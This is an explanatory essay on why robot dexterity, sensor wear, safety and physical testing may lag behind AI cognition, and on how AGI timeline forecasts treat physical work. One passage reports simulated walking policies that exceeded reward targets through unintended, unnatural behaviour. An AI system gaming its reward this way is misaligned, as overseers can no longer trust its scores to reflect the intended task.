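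Boston Dynamics chose a simpler design. Atlas's new hand has a thumb, three fingers and 13 degrees of freedom, up from seven. According to Fakti's *Boston Dynamics humanoid robot gets four-fingered hands*, people whose ring and little fingers were stuck together lost no dexterity in tests, so the engineers left out the little finger. The hand can carry 45 kg and has no exposed cables across its joints. *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article in which Alberto Rodriguez, the company's director of robot behaviour, calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". The article concludes that hands that pack everything into a human shape are, for now, good only for research and demonstrations.

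The Economist and the sceptics disagree partly because they mean different things by dexterity. If it means the number of ways a hand can move, the magazine is right. Second Thoughts notes that some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, but that none combines this with human-level sensitivity, strength and reliability. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, and The Economist itself quotes Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, as saying that robot hands can't match human ones for sensitivity.

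For now, robot hands seem easier to make than to control. Linkerbot, a Chinese manufacturer, produces about 5,000 a month, according to Arab 48's *الصين تراهن على الأيدي الروبوتية لتطوير البشر الآليين* (2026). Nathan Lepora, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, says in El HuffPost's *China quiere resolver uno de los principales problemas de la robótica* that the problem of making hands is already being solved, but nobody knows how to get robots to use them as people do. Rodriguez also regards AI as the main bottleneck for humanoids, according to the summary in *Boston Dynamics* of his interview with Koetsier. This fits the drill demonstration, in which Atlas had a suitable hand but still needed an operator.

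### Why a sensitive fingertip wears out

A robot's skin is typically an array of small pressure sensors, called taxels, beneath a flexible cover. In ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026), Zaki Hussein, founder of the sensor company Touchlab, explains that an overly rigid surface distorts the force it is meant to measure. Human skin avoids this by deforming around the object. A robot's skin needs some of this softness, but it also has to survive constant squeezing and rubbing.

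A grain of sand is hard to detect because it presses on a spot less than a millimetre wide, and the sensor's cover spreads that force out before it reaches the taxels (the individual sensing elements). In a soft, uniform material, the peak pressure from such a small contact falls roughly with the square of the depth, so it is about 16 times as high beneath half a millimetre of rubber as beneath two millimetres. A thin cover makes the grain much easier to detect but wears through sooner. A stiff outer layer would last longer but would spread the force over a wider area.

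The same fingertip also has to cope with very different forces. 1X says NEO's fingers can push with 45 newtons, which is 4,500 times the force of the grain if the grain presses with a hundredth of a newton. A sensor delicate enough to feel the grain has to survive the finger's full force repeatedly.

Robot skin doesn't grow back as human skin does, and wear can spoil its readings long before it falls apart. EE World's *How is the sense of touch being integrated into humanoid robots?* says that wear makes the calibration drift and can short-circuit taxels, the individual sensing elements. Drift particularly affects a learned policy, because the same grip no longer produces the readings the policy was trained on. Software can correct gradual drift, but it can't recover what a dead taxel would have measured. According to Second Thoughts, companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot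 fingertip, but none of these sensors stand up to heavy use.

A useful robot may not need to feel a grain of sand, however. Touchlab's sensor helped a robot hold a piece of melting ice by detecting the first signs of slipping. Hussein says the experiment suggests that this may not require the most elaborate hardware. Researchers at Zhejiang University combined vision with touch and reached 85% success on five complex tasks involving 25 objects, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tại sao tay robot không thể khéo léo như tay người*. The report doesn't include results without touch. Companies could also replace worn fingertips regularly, if they were cheap and each new one gave the same readings as the last.

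### Tendons, wires, heat and batteries

Tendon drives wear out too, not just fingertips. According to specifications listed by iFixit, NEO's tendon drive lasts two million cycles at normal load and 100,000 at three times that load. A hand that grasps something every ten seconds for 16 hours a day closes about 2.1 million times a year. If each grasp counts as one cycle, the drive would last almost a year at normal load but only about 17 days at triple the load.

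Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend every two seconds for 16 hours a day, that would take almost two years. Counting cycles doesn't catch every fault, though. Only after thousands of steps did some of Agility Robotics' humanoids begin to fall over whenever they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had gradually flexed until crouching disconnected a cable.

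Overheating can stop a robot much sooner. A year or two ago, Unitree's G1 could carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 to 60 minutes. An analyst quoted by Understanding AI says it can now work for 5 to 15 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of rest. Even with this improvement, it can work only about 33% to 60% of the time.

Batteries look like a smaller problem. NEO's battery holds 842 watt-hours and lasts four hours. Six minutes of fast charging adds another hour of use, so charging for eight hours of work would take about 48 minutes in total. A larger battery would mean fewer charging breaks but a heavier robot.

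Software can help with all of this, for example by moving the robot more gently or detecting faults early. A person at the controls could do the same, but a short demonstration doesn't show how long the robot will last. A robot can therefore pass the teleoperation test and still not last long enough for a company to use it.

### What a cheaper robot changes

In 2023, Unitree's humanoids cost 593,400 yuan on average, or about $82,600. By 2025 the average was down to 166,400 yuan, or about $23,000, which is a drop of 72%. Part of the drop may come from selling more of the smaller models. Understanding AI suspects that Unitree's cheap components make its robots' overheating worse.

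Ani Kelkar of McKinsey says in Jacobs's *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots goes on the machine. The other $80 pays for safety systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment. With the machine at a fifth of the cost, making it 72% cheaper would lower the total by only about 14%. More general software could reduce the work of setting up each robot, but it wouldn't by itself make a heavy machine safe to stand next to. Lighter humanoids might avoid some of the safety costs, if companies can show that the robots don't injure people.

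### Falling robots

Brooks thinks full-size walking robots are still too dangerous to be close to, and advises people to stay at least 3 metres away. When a humanoid starts to lose its balance, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to recover. If the recovery fails, cutting the power doesn't stop the legs, because they are already moving fast.

He adds that small humanoids give a false sense of safety. Doubling a robot's size in every direction makes it eight times as heavy, and he estimates that it then needs eight times as much energy for the same movements. His estimate does not account for falls, where the larger robot's centre of mass is also twice as high, so toppling over releases 16 times as much energy.

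But manufacturers don't have to scale robots up that way. The G1 is about 1.2 metres tall and weighs 35 kg, while NEO is about 1.7 metres tall and 30 kg. If their centres of mass are at the same fraction of their height, a falling NEO releases only about a fifth more energy than a falling G1. The old hydraulic Atlas would release nearly seven times as much as the G1. NEO also has a soft body, but 1X still won't let families with young children join its home trials.

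Agility keeps its humanoids in enclosures away from workers, but plans to let them out soon and have them slow down or stop when a person comes near. Other companies use wheels, which keep a robot upright without power but can't climb stairs. Brooks, whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, expects most future "humanoids" to have wheels. Better balancing software should make falls rarer, but it can't keep a two-legged robot standing when a motor, a battery or a cable fails.

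## Could AI systems do the missing engineering themselves?

Someone has to design fingertips that last and cables that stay connected, but it may not have to be a person. The argument that AI systems could do the engineering, and that robots would then soon catch up, has four steps:

1. Cognitive generality includes the skills that control, mechanical and materials engineers use at a computer.
2. A company can run many copies of a model at once. Anthropic already has about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any time, according to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*.
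3. Those copies would develop better controllers, motors, sensors and materials far faster than human engineers do.
4. Other fields would then stop limiting machine learning, because machine learning would be advancing them.

If this argument is right, anyone who expects cognitive generality soon should expect physical generality not long after. That outcome would count as "network plus engineering", with AI systems as the engineers. Most of the dispute is about step 3, because engineers also have to build prototypes and test them until they break.

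### People as hands

An AI without robots could still get physical work done by telling people what to do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, imagine workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. Lee thinks this could work a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

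Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take to keep an AI-run economy going. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. For example, if robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there for the other 1%.

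The claim that people could do an AI's manual work is easier to accept than the claim that robots will soon catch up, but an AI that relied on people would not itself have physical generality. The manual work would also happen at human speed, so an AI engineer could think of a new gripper in seconds and still wait days for someone to build it.

Some of the necessary knowledge may not be written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind only the machines and textbooks, restarting the factories might take decades, because thousands of workers know the right settings for particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on such knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that a sufficiently general AI could work it out by experiment. But those experiments would take time.

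### What faster thinking can't shorten

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* discusses hardware projects funded by the British research agency ARIA, including electronic skins, artificial muscles and replacements for gearboxes. AI could suggest materials or work out where to put the sensors in a skin, but someone would still have to make the skin and test whether it survives a month of hard use. The article predicts that AI will reduce the number of rounds of building and testing but not eliminate them, so prototyping would become the limit on progress.

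Some of its evidence is out of date. It cites robot hands that can carry only 4 to 9 kg, while Atlas's new hand carries 45 kg. But its point about testing still holds. The tendon drive in the hand of 1X's NEO lasts two million cycles at normal load, so a test rig that closes the hand once a second takes 23 days to wear it out. With a hundred rigs, engineers could compare a hundred designs in that time, but they would still have to wait 23 days before using the results to improve a design and test it again. Tripling the load wears the drive out in about 28 hours, but that helps only if engineers know how wear at triple load relates to wear at normal load, and they need some full-length tests to learn that.

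Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, shows how much such delays matter. If a fraction f of the development time cannot be shortened and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose a new robot hand takes five years to develop, and 40% of that time is physical testing. If AI did everything else instantly, the hand would still take two years, so development would be only 2.5 times as fast. Doing the other work ten times as fast would achieve most of that gain, making development 2.2 times as fast.

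The 40% is only an illustration, and the real share will differ between a control program and a new kind of artificial muscle. Waiting for a mould or a shipment of magnets also counts towards f. But the calculation assumes that AI engineers need as many tests as human ones. If better designs halved the number of rounds, testing would take one year instead of two, and the limit would rise to 5. Even a factor of 2.5 would fit ten years of hardware progress into four.

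### How much testing can simulation replace?

Simulation can reduce f by replacing physical tests with computation, which AI can speed up. In the robot hand example, the effect would be as follows.

| Share of physical testing moved into simulation | Physical testing left, as share of original time | Speed-up if everything else is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if everything else is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
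| None | 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Half | 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| Three quarters | 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| Nine tenths | 4% | 7.4 | 25 |

Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking, partly because small errors in friction matter more. Suppose a gripper holds a 300-gram glass, which weighs 2.9 newtons, between two fingers that each press with 3 newtons. Friction can support at most 2 × μ × 3 newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient. If the simulator uses 0.5 for μ, friction can support 3 newtons and the simulated glass stays up. But if the real value is 0.45, friction can support only 2.7 newtons and the real glass falls. The same 10% error rarely matters for walking, because a dry floor usually provides much more friction than the robot needs.

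Simulators also introduce errors when objects collide. The force between two hard objects can rise and fall within a fraction of a millisecond, but a simulator may update only once per millisecond. It therefore has to approximate the collision, for instance by letting the objects overlap slightly and then pushing them apart.

The amount of calculation is also a problem with soft materials. A tablecloth modeled as a grid of 100 by 100 points has 30,000 coordinates. Halving the spacing to capture finer folds takes four times as many points and usually shorter time steps. The simulator also has to find every place where the cloth touches itself, and it needs values for how easily that particular cloth stretches and bends.

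AI could help a great deal with writing simulators, perhaps well before it reaches general intelligence, because the work is mostly programming and physics. But someone still has to measure how a new rubber grips wet glass or how quickly a tendon frays. Better simulators should therefore save more testing on familiar materials than on new ones, which ARIA's projects are trying to develop.

Bugs are another problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that found 22 bugs in seven simulation benchmarks for robots. One benchmark counted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in the bin. After the auditors' corrections, one method's success rate on one set of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving it from last place to first. An AI system that used such scores to choose between its designs could reject the best one.

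### AI agents that write robot software

AI agents already do some robot engineering, most of it in software. Li and colleagues' survey covers several projects with measured gains.

| Project | What the AI wrote | Tested on | Success | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterEvolve | Reward functions | Eight families of humanoid tasks | 86.5% | 18.0% for a human-written reward |
| RoboCoach | Changes to the training code | Four tasks on real robots | 68% | 51% for reference policies with similar budgets |
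| PyRUA-DataFarm | A simulated copy of the task and a controller that demonstrates it | Five tasks on real two-armed robots | 93% | 84% for the same number of teleoperated demonstrations |

PyRUA-DataFarm used AI to generate robot training data, which is in short supply. A coding agent rebuilt each task in simulation from a single recording of the real robot, and a video model made the simulated runs look like camera footage. When the researchers changed the tablecloth and the lighting, the policy trained on this footage still succeeded 87% of the time, while the one trained on teleoperated demonstrations dropped to 46%. The AI usage cost about $21 to set up a task and 80 cents for each further run, or roughly $100 for a hundred demonstrations.

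High scores can also come from unintended behaviour. Li and colleagues describe another study of reward design in which nine simulated walking and crawling policies exceeded 75% of a reference reward. Human raters judged all nine unnatural.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) is the most ambitious experiment on real robots. With some human feedback, coding agents first wrote programs that judged whether the robot had succeeded and put the objects back for the next attempt. Then, without human help, the agents read research papers, changed the training code, ran the robots and studied the failures. The resulting policies succeeded in 99% of runs on tasks such as putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie, though the robot could retry up to eight times in each run.

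The same experiment shows that results in simulation can be misleading. Three agents, each based on a different company's model, learned to push a T-shaped block into place in a simulator, but two of them failed on the real robot. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to friction and movement that vary from trial to trial and from robot to robot.

Using eight robots instead of one cut the time to solve the block-pushing task from about five hours to two. By Amdahl's law, this 2.5-fold gain corresponds to about 31% of the work not speeding up, in which case even unlimited robots would do the work only about 3.2 times as fast as one. Physical testing was part of the cause, but the robots also often stood idle while the agents read logs and wrote code, and agents in larger teams spent more time summarising one another's work. Faster models would reduce these delays. The argument about physical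 testing is therefore weaker for tasks that a robot can attempt in seconds than for tests of parts that take weeks to wear out.

An agent can write code that runs without errors but doesn't train a working robot. In one project in Li and colleagues' survey, Claude Code wrote practice environments for simulated robots. On three of the five tasks, nine out of ten environments ran without errors, but none of those runs produced a successful policy. In another project, HARBOR, agents wrote the whole training setup, and the researchers tested the resulting policies on four real tasks with ten trials each. Policies trained in one simulator succeeded at most twice per task, while those trained in three other simulators succeeded four to nine times. The agents had trouble finding physical settings that gave stable control in the first simulator.

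Agents can also avoid the problem that large models are too slow to control a moving robot. *SEAR* (2026), which compares seven frontier models on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones, includes a mode in which the model writes a program beforehand and only that program runs while the robot is moving. This resembles conventional robot engineering, except that an AI writes the controller.

### AI agents that design robot bodies

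There is much less evidence about hardware. *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and Sun, 2025) used a language model to propose robot bodies with matching reward functions, then refined the best pairs. It reports better results than human-engineered designs on eight tasks. In *Debate2Create* (2025), one agent suggests changes to the body, and another criticises them and writes the reward function. Repeated rounds worked 18% to 35% better than generating a design in one pass.

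Part of that gain came from better training, since the new rewards also improved performance on four of five tasks when the body stayed the same. *Debate2Create* also tests only locomotion in a simulator, where an agent can find better leg proportions without having to choose a bearing, route a cable or keep a motor cool. These projects support the claim that AI can help design robots, but they provide very little evidence that it could develop a durable, sensitive hand.

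### Why AI research is the easier case

AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI now does. According to Raj, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. For more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large chunks under close human direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that the company measured.

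IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The figures therefore depend on the judgment of Anthropic's own models.

They also measure who does the work, not how much faster it goes. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, with all else unchanged, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because supervision takes time. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 as "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. The model also didn't cross the company's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research.

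Anthropic has run into Amdahl's law in its own work. As Claude wrote more code, reviewing it became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point "is not inevitable". The Decoder reports that the company still considers the trend unlikely to stall.

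Anthropic's figures are a poor guide to how fast AI could improve robots, because software is much easier to test. An agent can run its code in thousands of separate copies, discard the failures and restore the original. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that each attempt with a robot takes robot time, that someone or something has to put the objects back, and that restoring the old software doesn't repair a broken object. The robot also changes as it wears, so an improvement may stop working after the gripper has been replaced.

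Forecasts of the fastest progress rely on a feedback loop in which AI improves robots and also gets better at improving them. Many systems improve their robots, but in *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found none in the research literature that had demonstrated that it gets better at doing so with physical experience, even when they counted experience from physics simulators. A review by Luo, Bai and colleagues also found no physical study that had isolated such a gain.

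### How long would robots take to catch up?

Some robot developers expect general intelligence to arrive in software and in robots at about the same time. They argue that once AI systems act for people in the real world, they face the same problems as robots: they can't observe everything, and their actions have unpredictable results. The argument is plausible for planning and recovering from mistakes, but less so for touch and durability, which office software doesn't need. Results from 2026 also count against the two arriving together, since GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems but failed at most high-precision robot tasks.

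There are good reasons to expect faster progress in robotics once AI can do most knowledge work, but they don't establish another common view, that capable robots will follow within a few years at most. Supporters of this view reasonably point out that robot software is already improving quickly, that AI will speed this up, and that investors will put in much more money once success looks close. Money can pay for more laboratories and test rigs, but it can't shorten a 23-day wear test.

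In the Asterisk conversation, Cotra and Lee forecast a more demanding milestone than physical generality. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, with its power plants, chip factories and robots, that could keep growing if every human died. She thinks this may happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty. Yet he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so he expects the physical side to take decades longer.

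Cotra thinks today's robots lack good brains more than good bodies. She doubts that physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years after the capabilities exist. Those capabilities include operating robots and repairing power plants, so the couple of years covers only the time needed to put them to use, not the lag between AI becoming general at cognitive work and becoming general at physical work.

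Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching simpler robots. Six years before the conversation, he wrote that Starship's pavement delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The hardware worked, and the company has grown, but the robots are still not everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with human-level abilities to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots. Arithmetic gives a similar answer. If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double production every year, they will have built 100 million by the fourteenth year, or by the eighth if they quadruple production instead.

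Such figures matter for the economy and for Cotra's milestone, but physical generality requires only the ability, so ten capable robots in a laboratory could be enough. A reader of Inference Magazine's article argues, as Byrnes does, that a sufficiently advanced AI could operate unfamiliar robots at least as well as people do. That would remove most of the delay for tasks that existing robot bodies can do. For other tasks, the AI would still have to develop and test a better body.

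A more optimistic reply is that industry doesn't need robots to match human hands. A factory can bolt a screwdriver to a robot's arm, and engineers can design equipment so that a robot swaps a whole module without feeling for a hidden screw. AI systems could redesign much of the economy this way while factories were still building the robots, and people could do the remaining jobs until then. Lee partly agrees, since he thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. But redesigning a task doesn't give a robot the ability to do the original one, so an economy could automate nearly all its production this way and still have no robot that can reach behind an old cabinet and reconnect a loose cable by touch.

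## How does the answer change forecasts of when general capability arrives?

As of October 2026, the best-known forecasts put the arrival of general AI between 2027 and 2098. Part of this spread comes from disagreement about progress, and part from the wording of the questions. Some questions leave out physical work, one requires a single physical task, and others cover every job.

### What each question counts

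The narrowest target is the "automated coder". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that update. A later update shortened the project's timelines slightly further.

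The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at forecasting other events. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

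Metaculus, a forecasting website, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one, and only the second involves a robot.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at the main machine learning venues. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to consider whether this is feasible, not whether companies have adopted it. A separate question covers when machines could do every occupation. The newest results, published in September 2026, come from answers collected in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

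| Forecast | Physical requirement | Median | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, automated coder | None | Mid-2028, since moved slightly earlier | Early 2026 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | None | September 2027 | October 2026 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Assemble a model car once | November 2030 | October 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | None | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
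| AI Impacts, every task | All manual tasks | 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | All manual occupations | 2098 | December 2024 |

The AI Impacts median date for every task, including plumbing and surgery, is eight years earlier than the expert panel's median for office work. This suggests that physical work isn't the main reason for later dates, although the two groups consist of different people who answered at different times, and the panel's definition sets a demanding standard of its own.

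The condition "before 2100" also makes the panel's forecasts look earlier than they are. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then and, assuming it does, a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50/80, or 62.5%, which is around 2057. Panelists were also forecasting their own opinions, because they were asked when most of them would agree that AGI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the panel's use of questions about what panelists will say. One defence of such questions is that people may be more candid about others' views than about their own.

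The last two rows of the table are even harder to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers put the second milestone 56 years after the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was more than 69 years in the previous survey. Portfolio reports that the survey team can't fully explain the gap. Respondents may picture a list of separate problems when asked about "every task", but think of surgeons and nursery teachers when asked about "every occupation". Whatever the reason, the wording changed the forecast by more than most arguments about robotics would.

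A language model, one of LeCun's world models or a hybrid with many hand-written rules would all count for these questions, which don't specify how people will build the system. A small poll from October 2026 did address methods. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, using a definition of AGI that covers only intellectual tasks. Of those researchers, 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods are enough, and 26% said they might be.

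In the same poll, 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Since 52% and 66% add to 118%, at least 18% of the respondents must have held both views. The poll is too small to represent the field, but it shows that people can think current methods are not enough and a breakthrough is needed without expecting a long wait.

### Why the Metaculus gap does not measure robotics

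The two Metaculus medians are just over three years apart, and only the question with the later median involves a robot. But the questions also differ in several other ways, so the gap doesn't show that forecasters think robotics will add three years.

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires a single system to pass four tests. It must pass for a person in a text conversation, by the standard of an older chatbot prize, and correctly answer at least 90% of a set of questions about what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

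The Manifold prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same wording as the harder question. The robot must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The software must also answer exam questions across many subjects, solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges can send images and audio to try to expose it as an AI. This last test might delay the date as much as the model car does, because AI companies have little reason to build a product that hides that it is an AI for two hours.

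The robotic condition is also weaker than physical generality. The question allows the software to be "equipped with appropriate actuators", so engineers could build hands specifically for small plastic parts. It sets no time limit, and one demonstration is enough. A robot that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. The question can also resolve without a demonstration if the developers confidently and credibly state that their system meets the criteria.

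The task is harder because the software must also be a single unified system, not a set of specialised programs joined together. It must be able, for example, to report its progress while it builds the car. The question therefore allows a neural network to be combined with other engineering in the robot's body, but is stricter about the software. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the definition as too strict for anyone interested in remote work, because robotics lags, but also too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects.

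The gap has also changed for reasons that have little to do with robots.

| Date | Weakly general | First general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 years |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

The gap between the two forecasts shrank by about a year between the first two dates. Two thirds of that change came from forecasters moving their forecast for the question without a robot later by eight months. After June, both forecasts moved earlier, and the one for the harder question moved more. That could reflect the progress of robots in 2026, but better results in conversation or programming would have the same effect.

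Asking the same forecasters the same question with and without the model-car requirement would measure its effect more cleanly. Even then, the difference between the two medians would not generally equal the median delay, so the forecasters would have to estimate the delay directly.

### One trend or the slowest field

Suppose machine learning alone is enough, on the "network plus software" reading. A forecaster can then pick one measure of progress and extend it. If the measure is now H₀, the target is H and the measure doubles every d months, the target is

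d × log₂(H/H₀)

months away. The AI Futures Project's model works partly like this, using METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete to estimate how much further training an automated coder needs.

METR's time horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5 imply a doubling about every five months. Growing from 16 hours in May 2026 to 2,000 hours, about a year of work for one person, takes seven more doublings. At that rate, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in spring 2029. If the doubling time were seven months, it would get there in the middle of 2030. Raising the target to two years of work would add only one doubling. The forecast therefore depends little on the exact target, but heavily on the growth rate and on whether the measure tracks general ability at all.

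If general capability requires better control, hands and sensors as well as better machine learning, its arrival date depends on the slowest of these. Suppose three components each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2032. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all or none are ready by then, the chance is 50%.

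The truth is probably somewhere in between. AI systems that do engineering, for example, would speed up all three components. Say there is a 50% chance that such systems arrive early enough to give each component an 80% chance, and that each has only a 20% chance otherwise. Each component still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of getting all three is now

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

which is twice the figure for independent components, without any change in the forecast for any one of them.

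The same assumptions affect the median date. If the chance of having each component rises evenly from zero at the start of 2026 to 100% at the start of 2038, each has a median date of the start of 2032. If three such components advance independently, the chance of having them all reaches 50% when each is at 79%, in the middle of 2035, which is three and a half years later. If they advance together, needing all three adds no delay.

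Components can also replace one another. A robot might not need a better hand if its software became skilful enough with an old gripper. If the better hand and the skilful software each have an independent 50% chance of arriving, there is a 75% chance that at least one does. If the robot also needs two other independent components, each with a 50% chance, its chance of having everything it needs is about 19%, compared with 12.5% if only the better hand would do. Someone who thinks general manual work needs several fields can still expect it soon if they think the fields share a cause of progress or can make up for one another.

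### Ten conditions for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, made the best-known forecast built from separate conditions. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They estimated the chance of each condition assuming all the earlier ones had been met.

| Condition | Chance, given those above | Running product |
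|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI-caused delays do not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
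| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Robotics is a small part of why this estimate is so low, though people sometimes cite the estimate to show how much robotics will slow AI down. If cheap, good robots were certain, the total would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The running cost matters most. If that condition were certain to be met, the total would rise to 2.5%.

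Multiplying many probabilities also compounds shared errors, so a forecaster who slightly underestimates the chance of each condition will greatly underestimate the chance that all of them are met. The ten chances have a geometric mean of 58%, which gives a total of about 0.4%. If the mean were 79%, the total would be about 10%.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that most of these are not separate requirements, because better algorithms can make up for expensive chips and cheap chips can make up for inefficient algorithms. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers is above its average. Multiplying the 50% chances that each number is above its own average gives about 3%, but the right answer is 50%, because a high number can offset a low one.

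Christiano made the same point about robots, arguing that how good a robot's body has to be depends on the AI controlling it. He thought a very powerful AI could manage with existing bodies, while a weak one would need bodies far better than human ones. For an AI between the two, humanoids costing millions of dollars each might be good enough. He later explained that by "powerful" he meant well beyond human level, and that he assumed human-level AI would need cheap, human-like bodies. Sanders thought existing bodies could not do most human jobs even with human-level AI, partly because they don't repair themselves and lack the human body's dense sensors. The two therefore disagree more about how soon AI will go beyond human level than about current robots.

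The second condition, fast learning, is mostly about physical work too. Christiano argued that people learn most physical skills within ten years and that a company could run tens of thousands of copies of an AI at once. Even 10,000 one-hour rounds of practice, done one after another, would take little more than a year. Sanders answered that a game-playing program can practise very fast because a computer can simulate and score the game cheaply. Companies developing self-driving cars need real cars and human supervision, and he expected the same for many other jobs.

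In 2026, GPT-6 Astra folded a towel without any robot training from the researchers, which supports Christiano's view on this point, at least for simple tasks. Its failures at inserting and threading parts support Sanders's view, because the model may well need practice with real contact for those tasks.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate of running cost partly on how much computation a brain does, which they thought might be millions of operations each time a signal crosses a synapse. Christiano replied that conventional robot controllers like those of Boston Dynamics seem to move a robot more competently than a small animal moves its body, while using close to one operation per synapse. If so, brains are a poor guide to how much computation a task needs. Sanders answered that their estimate did not assume a computer must simulate neurons precisely.

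In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the reply about correlation was that the factors are "massively correlated" and that the estimates already allow for this. The 46% for chips and power, for instance, would be much lower if it did not assume that the earlier steps succeed. This reply is mathematically correct. In the example of three components with a shared cause, the first has a 50% chance of being ready, the second has a 68% chance if the first is ready, and the third has a 76% chance if both are ready. Multiplying these gives the correct answer of 26%.

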